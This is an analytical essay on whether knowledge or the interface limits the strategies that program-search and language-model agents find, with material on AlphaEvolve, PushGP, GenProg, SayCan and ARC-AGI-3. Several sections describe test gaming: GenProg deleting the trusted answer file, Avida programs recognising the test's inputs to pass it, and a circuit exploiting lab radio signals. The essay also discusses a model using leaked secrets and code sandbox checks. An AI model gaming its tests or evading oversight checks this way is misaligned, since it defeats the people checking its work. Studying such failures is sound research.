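Probabilities add up to one, so a model that makes familiar programs more likely has to make others less likely. Suppose the best 40-bit program looks nothing like what people write, and a model trained on human solutions proposes it once in 2^60 draws. The model then needs about a million times as many draws as blind search. Some sampling settings also discard unlikely words. If the program needs one of those words, its probability is zero, and the agent can't produce it any more than if the interface had excluded it.

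Silva finds a related trade-off in his own program-search engine. One of its methods works out part of a program's structure without using the score. This is fast, but he proves that the method misses almost all the sequences that a fixed program structure can produce when enough of that structure is left open. He also shows that if functions exist that are easy to compute but hard to invert, every polynomial-time method misses some short, fast programs.

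If 1% of the attempts go to blind search, the combined search is guaranteed to take at most about 100 times as long as blind search alone, however bad the model's guesses are. When the guesses are good, the blind attempts add about 1% to the search time. The guarantee helps little when blind search alone takes 35,000 years.

### Changing the model in Minecraft

If this account is right, replacing the model while keeping the interface should change which strategies an agent finds. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind in *VOYAGER*, using the video game Minecraft, where players gather materials and make tools from them. Their agent acts by writing JavaScript programs that control a character. GPT-4 proposes a task suited to the character's situation, writes the code, reads any error messages and judges whether the task succeeded. Programs that work go into a "skill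 library" for later programs to call.

Wang and colleagues' Minecraft agent obtained 5.7 times as many unique items when GPT-4 wrote its code as when GPT-3.5 did. Both models could submit any program, but GPT-4 was much more likely to write one that worked. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to GPT-4's better coding, so it is probably weak evidence of how many facts each model knew about Minecraft.

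Another of their tests used the same models but chose the tasks at random. The number of items found fell by 93%, because some tasks are too hard until others are done. Knowing what to attempt next mattered at least as much here as writing good code. GPT-4 also wasted attempts on things the interface didn't allow. It sometimes set itself the task of making a copper sword, which the game doesn't have, or called functions missing from its programming library.

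These models are long out of date, but a newer one did worse in the same system. In *VoyagerVision*, Smyth and Suglia (2025) replaced the original model with GPT-4o and changed the prompts only as much as it needed to function. GPT-4o took 19 rounds to make a stone pickaxe, compared with 11 for the original, and made an iron one in two of three runs, compared with all three. Three runs per version is very few. Smyth and Suglia suggest that the prompts may have suited the older model better. This is plausible because the probability of a strategy depends on the prompt as well as on what the model learned.

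In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, the language model only writes practice worlds for a separate agent, which learns by trial and error in a Minecraft-like game. That agent's average return was 17% higher than the strongest competing method's, and it won some late-game fights in which earlier methods always failed. Like the random-task test in Minecraft, this result indicates that knowledge can help a great deal by ordering attempts well, even when the acting agent was never trained on text.

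### Language models inside evolutionary search

Google DeepMind's FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve combine a language model with a search that needs no world knowledge of its own. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that starts from a few simple programs. The language model writes variations on them, an evaluator runs and scores each one, and the better ones become the starting point for the next round. Older evolutionary systems changed code at random, whereas the language model makes changes that a programmer might make.

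FunSearch evolves one function of up to 10 or 20 lines, uses millions of samples from the model and doesn't benefit from a larger one. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines, needs only thousands of samples and benefits from the best available models. A thousandfold drop in samples corresponds to about 10 bits, but we can't credit all of that to the better model, because AlphaEvolve's prompts also contain more feedback and its evaluations can run for hours.

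For hard problems, Georgiev and colleagues mostly used AlphaEvolve to evolve search procedures. Each procedure has a limited time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best mathematical object it can. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a search through millions of candidates, each of which takes little compute. The model uses its knowledge to choose the region to search, and the procedure then searches that region by brute force.

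Georgiev and colleagues also tested a weaker model. On a fairly simple problem about autocorrelation inequalities, it needed about twice as many calls as an expensive model, so the stronger model was worth one bit by the measure used above. The weaker model still cost less overall, because it was about 15 times cheaper per unit of input and 30 times cheaper per unit of output, and a few dollars were enough to beat the published result. The gap between the models tended to be larger on harder problems, and on one, constructing Nikodym sets, the cheap model never found the most elaborate solutions. Some runs that used only top models did worse than runs that occasionally used cheaper ones. Georgiev and colleagues think the weaker models may add variety, which would fit the worry that a good model concentrates too much on familiar ideas.

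Removing the evolutionary search also lowers performance. In Google DeepMind's own tests of AlphaEvolve, the evolutionary loop and the strong models each contributed significantly. *Co-evolving Agent Architectures and Interpretable Reasoning for Automated Optimization* (2026) tests a different system, which solves planning and scheduling problems. The language model DeepSeek-v3.2 alone scored 62.9%, and the full system built on it scored 87.0%. The paper attributes most of this gain to evolution and a smaller part to an added knowledge base. This doesn't show that knowledge matters less than search, because both versions had everything DeepSeek learned in training.

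In *AdaEvolve* (2026), a more recent system of the same kind, the language model also proposes new tactics whenever progress stalls. The researchers disabled the system's components one at a time on two problems, and removing these proposals reduced performance the most on both. The evolutionary loop kept running, so the drop came from weaker guidance about where to search.

All of these tests keep a language model, whereas PushGP evolves programs without one. But some of the gains may not need much knowledge. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four such systems and found that the most common edit was a change to a numerical constant. They also took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned the constants with an ordinary optimiser, allowing 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of 15 cases,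 this matched or beat the best score of the whole run. About 30% of the lines that the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier, so much of the search was repetition.

People also supply knowledge that ablating the software cannot reveal. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who worked with AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that guided it towards valid solutions. By Silva's reasoning, a well-designed score, which in these cases came from a mathematician, can be worth many bits of information.

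### Does knowledge enlarge the space?

A defender of the knowledge position could object that knowledge also adds strategies, as well as making existing ones more likely. For example, a model apparently can't use a software library it doesn't know about. Pelleriti and colleagues have some evidence that such knowledge is valuable. Edits that brought in an outside library had 3.58 times the odds of raising the score. But only 104 of more than 10,000 edits brought in a library, and this was the one label on which the automatic judge and the human checkers agreed poorly.

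The reply relies on the earlier distinction between executing a strategy and finding it. The line "import scipy" loads a scientific computing library for any agent that types it on a machine where the library is installed. The line has 12 characters, and 95 printable characters give about 5 × 10^23 strings of that length, so an agent typing at random would take practically forever to write it. The library is still in that agent's strategy space. If someone deletes the library and cuts off the network, the same line fails for every agent. A knowledgeable model might then rewrite the functions it needs from memory, but that program was also always available to any agent that could type it.

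I think this reply is correct, but the distinction blurs in at least three places, most clearly with secrets. An agent facing a server protected by a 128-bit key can in principle type the right key, but there are about 3 × 10^38 possibilities, so the server is practically out of reach. If the key appeared in the model's training data, one attempt is enough. Achille and Soatto use a similar case, a function that can only be inverted by trying every input, to show that lucky guesses don't help, because a machine that guesses some of the bits finishes sooner but succeeds proportionally less often. Only information about that particular key shortens the search, so a supervisor who counts the server as unreachable is assuming that the model lacks such information.

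The distinction is also less clear for strategies that depend on what the agent observes. An agent that chooses legal chess moves at random could play one perfect game by luck, but it would be odd to say that it can carry out the strategy "answer every move with the best reply". That strategy requires computation, and an agent that can only make legal moves has to do the computation internally. A random typist with a shell could by luck write a strong chess program once, and the program would then play well in every game. So what a system can reliably execute on a closed interface depends partly on what it already contains.

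Finally, agents can turn knowledge into actions by storing the programs they write, as DynaSaur's agent does. Wang and colleagues gave Voyager's skill library to AutoGPT, another agent built on GPT-4, and tested it on four tasks it had not seen. AutoGPT solved three of the four at least once with the library and none without it. Every program in the library could already be executed through the game's basic functions, but a list of AutoGPT's primitive actions would now include some that came from GPT-4's knowledge of how to write code.

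## Program search without world knowledge

Anything a language model proposes may come partly from its training, so tests of language models can't show what search can find by itself. Older program-search systems are better evidence because they start with little or no knowledge of files, people or the physical world. Some have found strategies that surprised the people who built them.

### How genetic programming works

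Genetic programming imitates biological evolution. PushGP, a widely studied version, writes programs in a language called Push, which keeps each type of data on its own stack. An add instruction, for example, replaces the top two numbers on the number stack with their sum. If the stack holds fewer than two numbers, the instruction does nothing. Nearly any random sequence of instructions therefore runs without an error, which is useful because PushGP starts with random programs.

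Hernandez, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis*, ran PushGP with settings that amount to the following procedure:

1. Create a population of 1,000 random programs.
2. Take a random quarter of the available examples, each of which gives an input and the correct output. Run every program on them and record its error on each one.
3. To choose a parent, put these examples in random order. Keep only the programs with the lowest error on the first example, then only the best of those on the next, and continue until one program is left. Use a new order for every parent.
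4. Copy each parent with random changes. The mutation rate, which governs how often instructions appear or disappear, is 0.09.
5. Replace the population with the 1,000 copies and return to step 2. Stop after 1,200 generations, or earlier if a program gets every example right.

Step 3 lets a program become a parent if it handles a few difficult examples well, even when its total error is high. Nothing in the procedure depends on what the task is about.

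A full run tests about 1.2 million programs. When there are 200 examples, the search runs each program on 50 of them, for a total of 60 million executions. If Push had 100 instructions, there would be a million possible three-instruction programs, so a blind search of this size could test only a small fraction of the longer ones. Finding longer programs that work therefore depends on scores that show which wrong programs are closer to being right.

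### PushGP against GPT-4o

Hernandez and colleagues gave the same 25 programming tasks to PushGP and to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The tasks came from PSB2, a benchmark drawn from coding websites and university homework. PushGP received only examples. GPT-4o received the examples, a written description of the task, or both, and had to answer with a Python function that imported no packages. Each method had 100 attempts at each task, with each attempt being a whole run for PushGP and a single query for GPT-4o. An attempt succeeded only if the program also produced the correct output for 2,000 further examples.

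With 200 examples, PushGP solved 17 tasks at least once. GPT-4o solved 15 from examples alone, 13 from descriptions alone and 18 from both. PushGP solved five tasks that GPT-4o did not solve even with both, which brings their combined total to 23. On four of those five, PushGP succeeded so rarely that its lead over GPT-4o could be due to chance.

The number of successes in 100 attempts varied enormously from task to task:

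| Task | PushGP, examples | GPT-4o, examples | GPT-4o, description | GPT-4o, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fizz Buzz | 82 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Spin Words | 0 | 52 | 100 | 100 |
| Coin Sums | 17 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| Middle Character | 75 | 9 | 100 | 99 |
| Basement | 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Twitter | 56 | 11 | 0 | 11 |

The Spin Words task is to write a program that reverses every word of five or more letters. Given only examples, GPT-4o needed about two queries per success. PushGP tried up to 120 million programs across 100 runs and found none that worked. By the measure used earlier, the gap is more than 25 bits, although some of it may come from the difference between Push and Python.

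By contrast, PushGP did better on Coin Sums, a task about making up an amount of money from coins. It succeeded 17 times, while GPT-4o never succeeded when given only the examples. GPT-4o had probably been trained on many coin problems, but it also failed with the description alone. With both, it succeeded 76 times. Apparently it needed the description to recognise the problem and the examples to get the details right.

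A description can also contain most of the strategy. The Middle Character description specifies returning the middle character of an odd-length string and the two middle characters of an even-length string, which leaves very little to search for. The comparison using examples alone is therefore the most informative here. Both systems solved ten tasks under that condition, with GPT-4o significantly more reliable on four of them and PushGP on five.

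The number of tasks solved overstates how reliably PushGP works, because a task counts as solved if just one of 100 runs succeeds. Over all 2,500 attempts, PushGP succeeded in about 18%, compared with 23% for GPT-4o with examples and 54% for GPT-4o with both. PushGP also depended more on having many examples. With 50 instead of 200, it solved 14 tasks, while GPT-4o solved 14 from examples alone and still solved 18 from both.

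This comparison calls for caution because the conditions were unequal. GPT-4o answered each query once and could not run its code, read the errors and try again, whereas PushGP tested every candidate. On the other hand, GPT-4o's training used far more computing power than any PushGP run. Hernandez and colleagues recommend matching the information, the number of attempts and the total computing resources, but they left matching computing resources for future work. Most of the tasks are also available online, so GPT-4o may have seen solutions. PushGP had some indirect help too, because the researchers chose settings that had worked well on this benchmark or its predecessor.

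GPT-4o is also an old model, and earlier comparisons suggest that a newer one would solve more. In *Choose Your Programming Copilot*, Sobania, Briesch and Rothlauf (2021) tested GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on an earlier OpenAI model. It solved 15 of the 25 tasks in PSB2, while published genetic programming systems had solved 17. On an older set of 29 tasks, Copilot solved 24 and the best two families of genetic programming solved 25 each. When Sobania's group repeated the PSB2 test for a paper published in 2024, Copilot solved 20. Although genetic programming was slightly ahead in 2021, Sobania and colleagues did not think it was mature enough to help working programmers, because it took too long, needed too many hand-labelled examples and produced code that people found hard to read.

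We therefore can't conclude much from the comparison about which method is better today, but it is decent evidence that a search with no world knowledge can find many small programs, including some that a large language model missed.

### AM, Eurisko and the choice of language

In a program search, the language in which programs are written can matter as much as the search itself. The classic case is AM, a program built in the 1970s by Douglas Lenat, who later co-authored the Knowledge Principle. In *AM*, Lenat (1976) presented mathematical discovery as a search guided by heuristics, or rules of thumb. The program began with about 100 incomplete concepts from elementary set theory and 250 heuristics. It kept a queue of small tasks, each with reasons for pursuing it, such as looking for a generalisation of prime numbers because primes had turned out to be useful. Lenat's *Automated Theory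 Formation in Mathematics* reports that in about an hour AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts and theorems, including the natural numbers, arithmetic and the theorem that every whole number above one has a unique factorisation into primes.

AM's heuristics contained a good deal of knowledge about how to do mathematics, and Lenat originally regarded them as the source of the program's power. But the new fields AM opened up required new heuristics, which it could not discover. Lenat built a successor, Eurisko, to discover heuristics as well, but this proved much harder than he had expected.

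Lenat and Brown offered an explanation for AM's apparent success in their 1983 paper *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. AM stored its concepts as short pieces of code in Lisp, a programming language with close ties to the foundations of mathematics, and made new concepts by editing that code. A small edit to a useful mathematical function in Lisp often produces another. For example, a Lisp function can test whether two lists are equal by comparing their first items and then applying itself to the rest. If an edit removes the comparison, the function tests whether the lists have the same length, which is a step towards the concept of number.

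Heuristics did not have this relationship with Lisp, so the same kinds of edit mostly turned a good heuristic into a useless one. Lenat therefore developed a new language for Eurisko in which simple edits to a heuristic would usually give something meaningful. He then applied Eurisko to subjects including number theory, programming and fleet design for Traveller, a science-fiction game.

According to the science writer George Johnson, Eurisko designed ships, simulated battles, analysed the results and adjusted the fleets. It also gave each concept a value of up to 1,000. Energy guns started at 500 but fell to 100 after many battles, because ships could easily carry enough armour against them. The changes to the fleets were random at first, but Eurisko's records later showed patterns, such as the advantage of having more ships.

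Lenat and Brown's explanation is an early argument that AM's success depended heavily on its action language. The choice of language affected how many edits separated one useful function from the next. It hardly affected which mathematical functions AM could express, because Lisp, like most programming languages, can express any computation. The explanation therefore supports the interface position less than it seems to. Levin's bound depends on the language in the same way, because a program that takes 40 bits in one language may take 60 in another, and the search then takes about a million times as long.

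So a language can contain knowledge about which strategies are worth trying, even when the search using it has none. John McCarthy put some of that knowledge into Lisp, and Lenat put some into Eurisko's language. This is a problem for both positions, since neither the model nor the size of the strategy space accounts for the result. Present-day tools also contain such knowledge. A command that downloads a file in one line makes certain strategies easy to find because a programmer thought people would want them.

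The explanation is persuasive, but it has little experimental support. A direct test would run the same heuristics on the same concepts in two languages and count the useful results. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure, despite its interesting behaviour, because nobody had run follow-up studies of why it succeeded and failed. Haase (1987) gives Lenat more credit in *Discovery Systems*, noting that AI researchers usually dropped a project after a few successful examples and rarely tried to explain its problems.

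### The circuit that became a radio

PushGP's programs affect only their own stacks, and AM worked with mathematical concepts. Searches that act on physical equipment can produce a different kind of surprise.

In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell describe an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. The target rate was 25,000 times per second. Engineers usually set the rate with a capacitor, but Layzell wanted a circuit without one. He used a board with ten transistors and a grid of electronic switches that could connect them in every possible combination. For each candidate, a computer set the switches, waited 5 milliseconds for the measuring equipment to settle, took 20 readings over about 2 milliseconds and calculated a score.

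In preliminary experiments, Layzell rewarded only actual oscillation. This did not work, because a random network of transistors is extremely unlikely to oscillate. He then rewarded any strong output, even noise, to get the search started. Of 20 runs with the new score, ten produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency.

Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. The signals were stable enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score.

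A radio receiver of this kind needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The circuit board's metal tracks served as the aerial, and an open switch connected to them, with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms, provided the input. The search varied only the switch settings, but through them it could use the transistors, the switches' own electrical quirks, the wiring and the radio waves in the laboratory. It had no information about any of these, only a score for each candidate.

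Other circuits also relied on equipment in the room. In earlier experiments, some stopped working when Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope he used to measure them. Some oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Although the declared interface consisted of switches, the effective one included the whole laboratory.

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because a programmer has to specify in advance which parts of the environment can affect the circuit. If the programmer leaves out radio waves, the search cannot find a radio. This is a strong point for the interface position, since the same search procedure with the same list of switches would have different strategies available in the laboratory and in a simulation. They also simulated the successful oscillators, including all the stray electrical effects they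 expected, and the simulated circuits did not oscillate.

But a simulation has unintended possibilities of its own. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of search with surprising results. In one, Robert Feldt was evolving software to stop aircraft gently as they landed on a carrier. The search soon produced braking forces so large that the simulator could not store the number, which rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore calculated almost no stress on the aircraft and gave a perfect score.

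We can't tell from these accounts how often this happens. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for anecdotes and chose the best of 90 submissions, so they had no count of the many searches that did nothing unusual. But one well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that a system needs world knowledge to find a strategy its designers had not imagined.

### The repair system that deleted the answers

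GenProg uses genetic programming to try to repair faulty software. A user supplies a program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. GenProg makes altered copies of the program, mostly by deleting, moving or duplicating code already in the program. It scores each copy by the tests the copy passes and continues from the better ones. *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code* (Schulte, Forrest and Weimer, 2010) applies the same general approach to assembly code, the low-level instructions that a processor carries out.

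Westley Weimer, one of GenProg's creators, described one of its failures in a talk, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013). A test compared a program's output file with a file of trusted answers, and GenProg's repair deleted the trusted file and output nothing. Lehman and colleagues, who cite the work on assembly code for this incident, report that many perfect scores appeared suddenly after several generations. One candidate had deleted the answers, so the test also gave full marks to all the other candidates, although their programs were still broken.

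GenProg searched over edits to one program, but the edited program could change files when it ran, including the ones that determined its score. GenProg had no concept of a file, a test or cheating. Its starting material did contain human knowledge, because people had written the program under repair, and a search that rearranges working code has a big advantage over one that starts from random instructions.

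A language-model agent could delete the same file after reading the test script and working out what would happen if the answers were missing. Someone who saw only the missing file and the perfect score could not tell which kind of system had deleted it. The outcome is therefore weak evidence of how much a system knows, much weaker than the number of attempts it needed.

The same talk lists several other flawed repairs. A web server had a security hole in the function that receives data from users. With five tests to pass, GenProg fixed the hole by removing the function. After the researchers added a sixth test, it found a good repair. A sorting program only had to produce output in sorted order, so GenProg made it return an empty list. In another case, two pieces of test software interpreted an error code differently, so a crash counted as a pass, and GenProg produced a program that always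 crashed.

Weimer turned what these solutions have in common into a checklist for anyone writing tests: whether an empty program can pass, whether one that runs forever can, and whether one that always crashes can. Such programs are very short or easy to produce by breaking an existing one, so a random search finds them early. A later repair system that could only remove functionality did about as well as GenProg on the same set of bugs.

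Some of GenProg's candidates affected things outside the tests. Some shut down the command shell that had started them, or used so much memory that the operating system killed GenProg itself. Others sent developers so many emails that Amazon, whose computers the researchers were renting, warned the researchers that they looked like spammers. There is no sign that the emails helped any candidate pass a test. They were accidents, and they show that a system able to act outside its tests can affect people without having any strategy that involves them.

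Even a narrow interface can allow a strategy like deleting the answers. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 class competition at the University of Texas at Austin, in which student programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry was an evolved neural network that could only choose squares. It won many games by choosing squares extremely far away. The opposing programs expanded their stored boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed. The search needed no knowledge of computer memory to find this strategy, because a crash counted as a win.

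### Why the strategies stay short

Deleting a file, returning an empty list and naming a distant square are each a single step. The radio is more complex, but it is a fixed arrangement of parts. In contrast, when a person writes to an employee, gets a password from the reply, logs in and alters a record, each step uses the result of the one before.

A few of the accounts that Lehman and colleagues collected come closer to this. In one, Charles Ofria was studying Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves and compete, and wanted to keep the programs from evolving to copy faster. He paused the system after each mutation, tested the mutant separately and removed it if it copied faster than its parent. The programs evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying when they received them. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. Certain tasks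 sped up copying, and the programs evolved to perform these only some of the time, so a fraction of them passed the test and copied faster afterwards.

This conditional strategy would look deceptive in a person, but its first version depends only on whether a program has received a particular input. The programs also faced this test constantly, so any program that was slightly better at passing it left more descendants.

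Avida has produced longer programs too. In an experiment by Richard Lenski and colleagues, about half the populations evolved a way to check whether two 32-bit numbers are equal, using between 17 and 43 instructions. With only 20 kinds of instruction, there would be about 10^22 possible sequences of 17, far too many to find a working one by guessing. But Avida also rewards simpler logical functions, which served as intermediate steps. In two cases, a mutation that halved the programs' fitness allowed a later one to complete the function.

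Silva's calculations showed that a search needs far fewer attempts when the score rewards each correct choice separately. Without such rewards, if a random attempt gets any given step right once in 100 times, PushGP's budget of 1.2 million candidates is enough to find a strategy of about three steps.

Many real goals have no intermediate rewards. Entering three-quarters of a password doesn't unlock anything, and an email that almost persuades someone to reply looks the same to the sender as one that nobody read. A designer can add intermediate rewards, as Layzell did when he gave credit for noise. But the designer must know roughly which stages lead to the goal, and the added rewards create new ways to score well without reaching it. The reward for noise got the search for an oscillator started, but it also let a circuit that amplified radio signals score so well.

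Slow trials, such as messages to strangers, are another obstacle. Layzell's equipment could test 1.2 million candidates in under three hours, but at one message a day the same number would take about 3,300 years. Running trials in parallel helps only if there are enough people to write to and they don't warn each other.

Failed attempts can also damage the environment that the search needs. A candidate that deletes the answers changes the score of every later candidate, and one that makes the operating system kill GenProg ends the search. Blind search relies on millions of failures, and few people would allow that many on a machine they cared about, so researchers usually run candidates in a sealed environment that they can reset. This closes off much of the interface, which probably helps explain why clear examples of agents with little knowledge and an open interface are so hard to find.

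The length of an evolved program can also be misleading. In many genetic programming experiments, programs keep growing without getting better, which researchers call bloat. Lehman and colleagues explain that random changes are less likely to hit something important in a program full of code that does nothing, so its offspring are more likely to work as well as it does. The extra code makes harmful mutations less likely but adds no steps to the program's strategy, and the search slows down as programs get bigger.

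None of these obstacles is absolute. In 1990, Tom Ray ran Tierra, another world of self-copying programs, with no score except survival and reproduction. Parasites soon appeared that used a neighbour's copying code instead of carrying their own, and then other programs evolved that took processor time from the parasites. Ray had written the first program and designed an instruction set that tolerated random changes, but he had not designed these strategies. Biological evolution is a far stronger example, since it began without knowledge of the world and eventually produced animals that hunt in groups and build tools. It took billions of years, with vast numbers of organisms living at once and many intermediate stages that were useful in themselves.

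By then, however, the organisms had acquired knowledge. Their genes and brains stored what had worked before, just as AlphaZero's network came to store a great deal about chess. A long enough search that keeps its results produces the knowledge that an agent needs, according to the knowledge position. AlphaEvolve shortens the process by having a language model propose the changes, so its search starts with knowledge that people had already written down.

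Most of the systems described here keep little of what they find. Adrian Thompson, whose work preceded Layzell's, took 5,000 generations to evolve a circuit that could tell a high tone from a low one. The circuit worked only at the temperature of his laboratory and relied on peculiarities of the chip he used. PushGP starts each run with random programs, even if it has just solved a similar task. GPT-4o used the same trained network for all 25 tasks, while PushGP had to try up to 1.2 million candidate programs in every attempt at each task.

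## Language models confined to fixed tool menus

PushGP and GPT-4o both answered every task with a program, so we can't use their results to judge how much knowledge helps an agent whose means of action are narrow. For that we need a language model that knows a great deal about the world but can only choose from a fixed list of tools. Some lists leave the model nothing to fill in. If the tools have fields for code or free text, though, even a short list can allow far more actions than it has tools.

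### Choosing a robot's next skill

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, used Google's language model PaLM to direct a one-armed robot in an office kitchen. The robot already had a set of separately trained skills, each with a short description such as "find a sponge". Their system, SayCan, chooses among the skills as follows:

1. A person gives an instruction, such as "I spilled my drink, can you help?"
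2. For every skill on the list, the language model gives the probability that its description is the right next step.
3. A second network estimates the probability that the robot would succeed at each skill from its current situation.
4. The system multiplies the two probabilities, and the robot carries out the skill with the highest product.
5. The system adds that skill to the text of the plan and returns to step 2, until "done" gets the highest score.

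Suppose the language model gives "pick up the sponge" a probability of 0.6 and "find a sponge" 0.3. If no sponge is in view, the second network might give the robot a 0.05 chance of picking one up and a 0.9 chance of finding one. The products are 0.03 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge.

Here PaLM only scores descriptions that people wrote. Ahn and colleagues point out that a language model that could answer freely might respond to the spill with "I can call you a cleaner". This is a sensible strategy, and a model that suggests it has the relevant knowledge. But the robot has no skill for calling anyone, so SayCan can't choose that strategy and brings a sponge instead.

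Knowledge still made a large difference to how well the robot used its list. In a mock kitchen, SayCan with PaLM planned correctly for 84% of 101 instructions and carried out 74%. With a smaller model, FLAN, it planned correctly for 70% and carried out 61%. When the researchers removed the language model and matched each instruction to the most similar known command, the robot carried out 9%, all of them requests for a single skill. The robot could have performed the successful plans under any of these conditions, so the better model helped it find more of the plans already available to it but did not make new ones possible.

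Ahn and colleagues drew up 551 skills involving 17 objects, and used those that performed well and combined easily. All 551 would allow about 2.6 × 10^27 ten-step plans. That is too many for anyone to read, but every plan consists of moving around a kitchen, opening and closing drawers, and handling a few familiar objects. Some plans could be unwelcome, such as throwing away someone's lunch, but the list of skills would still be a good starting point for working out the worst the robot could do.

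The researchers later added three skills for using a drawer, along with an example in the prompt. SayCan then planned all 21 drawer requests correctly, although the robot carried out only 33% of them. PaLM needed no retraining, so it apparently already had enough knowledge of drawers to plan with them, but it could not use that knowledge until the researchers extended the menu.

### Writing programs over robot controls

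To move a can a bit to the right, a system like SayCan needs a skill for that movement. *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) avoids this requirement by having the language model write a short Python program for each new instruction. The prompt names the robot's available functions, such as one that finds an object and one that moves the gripper, and gives examples of instructions with matching code. If the model's program calls a function that doesn't exist, the system can ask the model to write that function too.

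To move the can, the program grasps it, reads the gripper's position, adds a small amount to one coordinate and opens the gripper at the new position. Programs can also contain loops. When asked to keep moving a red block as long as it was to the left of a blue bowl, the model wrote a loop that checks both positions and moves the block 5 centimetres at a time.

Liang and colleagues compared this method with a language model that planned in ordinary words. In a simulation with ten coloured blocks and ten bowls, some tasks required precise geometry, such as placing blocks in a diagonal line. The programs succeeded in 62% of trials on these tasks even when the instructions and details were new. The planner couldn't attempt them, because it had no way to express the necessary positions. On new multi-step tasks that both could attempt, the programs succeeded in 80% of trials and the planner in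 64%.

The advantage came from combining operations. A language model may know how to calculate the midpoint between two objects, but it can't use this knowledge if its menu contains only "pick up the block" and "put it in the bowl". A program can calculate the midpoint and pass the result to the robot.

The programs were still limited in what they could do. Before running one, the system checked that it contained no import statements, no special variables beginning with two underscores and no calls to the Python functions exec and eval, which run text as code. The system also limited programs to the functions that the researchers supplied. So although the model could write infinitely many programs, they all acted through the same robot controls. A gap in the check might have let a program do much more.

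### Where robot control stands

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo et al., 2026) places SayCan and Code as Policies at opposite ends of a spectrum. SayCan chooses one skill at a time, while Code as Policies writes a program that makes the choices as it runs. The review concludes that "a program is only as capable as the interface it calls". For example, in the CaP-X study, which introduced the benchmark CaP-Bench, models performed better when designers supplied high-level functions and worse when designers removed them.

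A ready-made menu can help a weaker model and hinder a stronger one. Embodied Skill Bench, one of the studies in the review, offers 250 skills through a common interface. Skills selected for each task raised a weaker model's success from 11% to 63% on 100 tasks. In a separate run, restricting the strongest model to the skills lowered its success from 92% to 61%. A good menu contains some of its designers' knowledge, which helped the weaker model, but the strongest model could apparently write better routines for itself.

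In OpenRUA, another system that Li and colleagues describe, the model gets little more than a terminal, documentation and access to the robot's sensors and motion commands. On two sets of modified manipulation tasks, Claude Opus 5 succeeded 72.5% of the time and the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 24.0%. Success seems to depend more on the model when the interface has few ready-made skills, because the model has to devise the skills that a menu would have supplied.

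Choosing one tool call at a time can work better than writing a program in advance. In a comparison from a system called URAI, agents that chose again after every tool call succeeded 56% of the time, while programs written in advance succeeded 24% of the time with the same tools. The agents could respond to surprises. An ideal program would include those responses, but the model has to write them before anything has gone wrong.

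An agent's original menu of tools can understate what it can do if the agent is able to add new ones. In ELEVATE, a coding agent controls a four-legged robot with an arm, using a library of movement skills. When repeated failures suggest that a skill is missing, the agent trains a new one in simulation and uses it in its program. It succeeded at least 98.4% of the time on five tasks for which the original skills were insufficient. Agents restricted to a fixed library failed on these tasks, although they didn't have the same amount of computing power.

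### Unfamiliar games with a few inputs

Language models learn about kitchens from text, so SayCan's results depend on many facts about sponges and drinks as well as on general ability. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI for general intelligence, tried to keep such facts out of its benchmark *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It consists of 135 small video games without letters, numbers or recognisable symbols. The games rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity, and nobody tells the player the rules or the goal.

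In ARC-AGI-3, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Each game accepts some or all of seven kinds of input: five keys, an undo action and a click on any cell. According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), players had 4 options per turn in the preview games that used only arrow keys, 4,096 in those that used only clicks and 4,100 in those that used both. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (October 2026) still describes the same kinds of input.

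Random play gets almost nowhere in these games. Except for the deliberately easy first levels, the foundation aimed to exclude any level that a random player would win more than once in 10,000 attempts. Players also need to use few actions to score well. To score a level, the foundation divides the human baseline by the number of actions the player used, then squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions and an AI system needs 100, it gets (10/100)^2, or 1%. Official tests stop a model after five times as many actions as a typical human needs.

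When the benchmark came out in March 2026, people could solve every game, but the best language model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the April revision of *ARC-AGI-3*. Six months later, the best official scores were close to perfect.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% on its Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work.

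The two headline scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 98.6% on the one with better memory. At the low setting, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%. Better memory therefore raised Astra's score by 35.9 percentage points at the maximum setting and 80.5 at the low setting, although it gave Astra no new way to affect the games.

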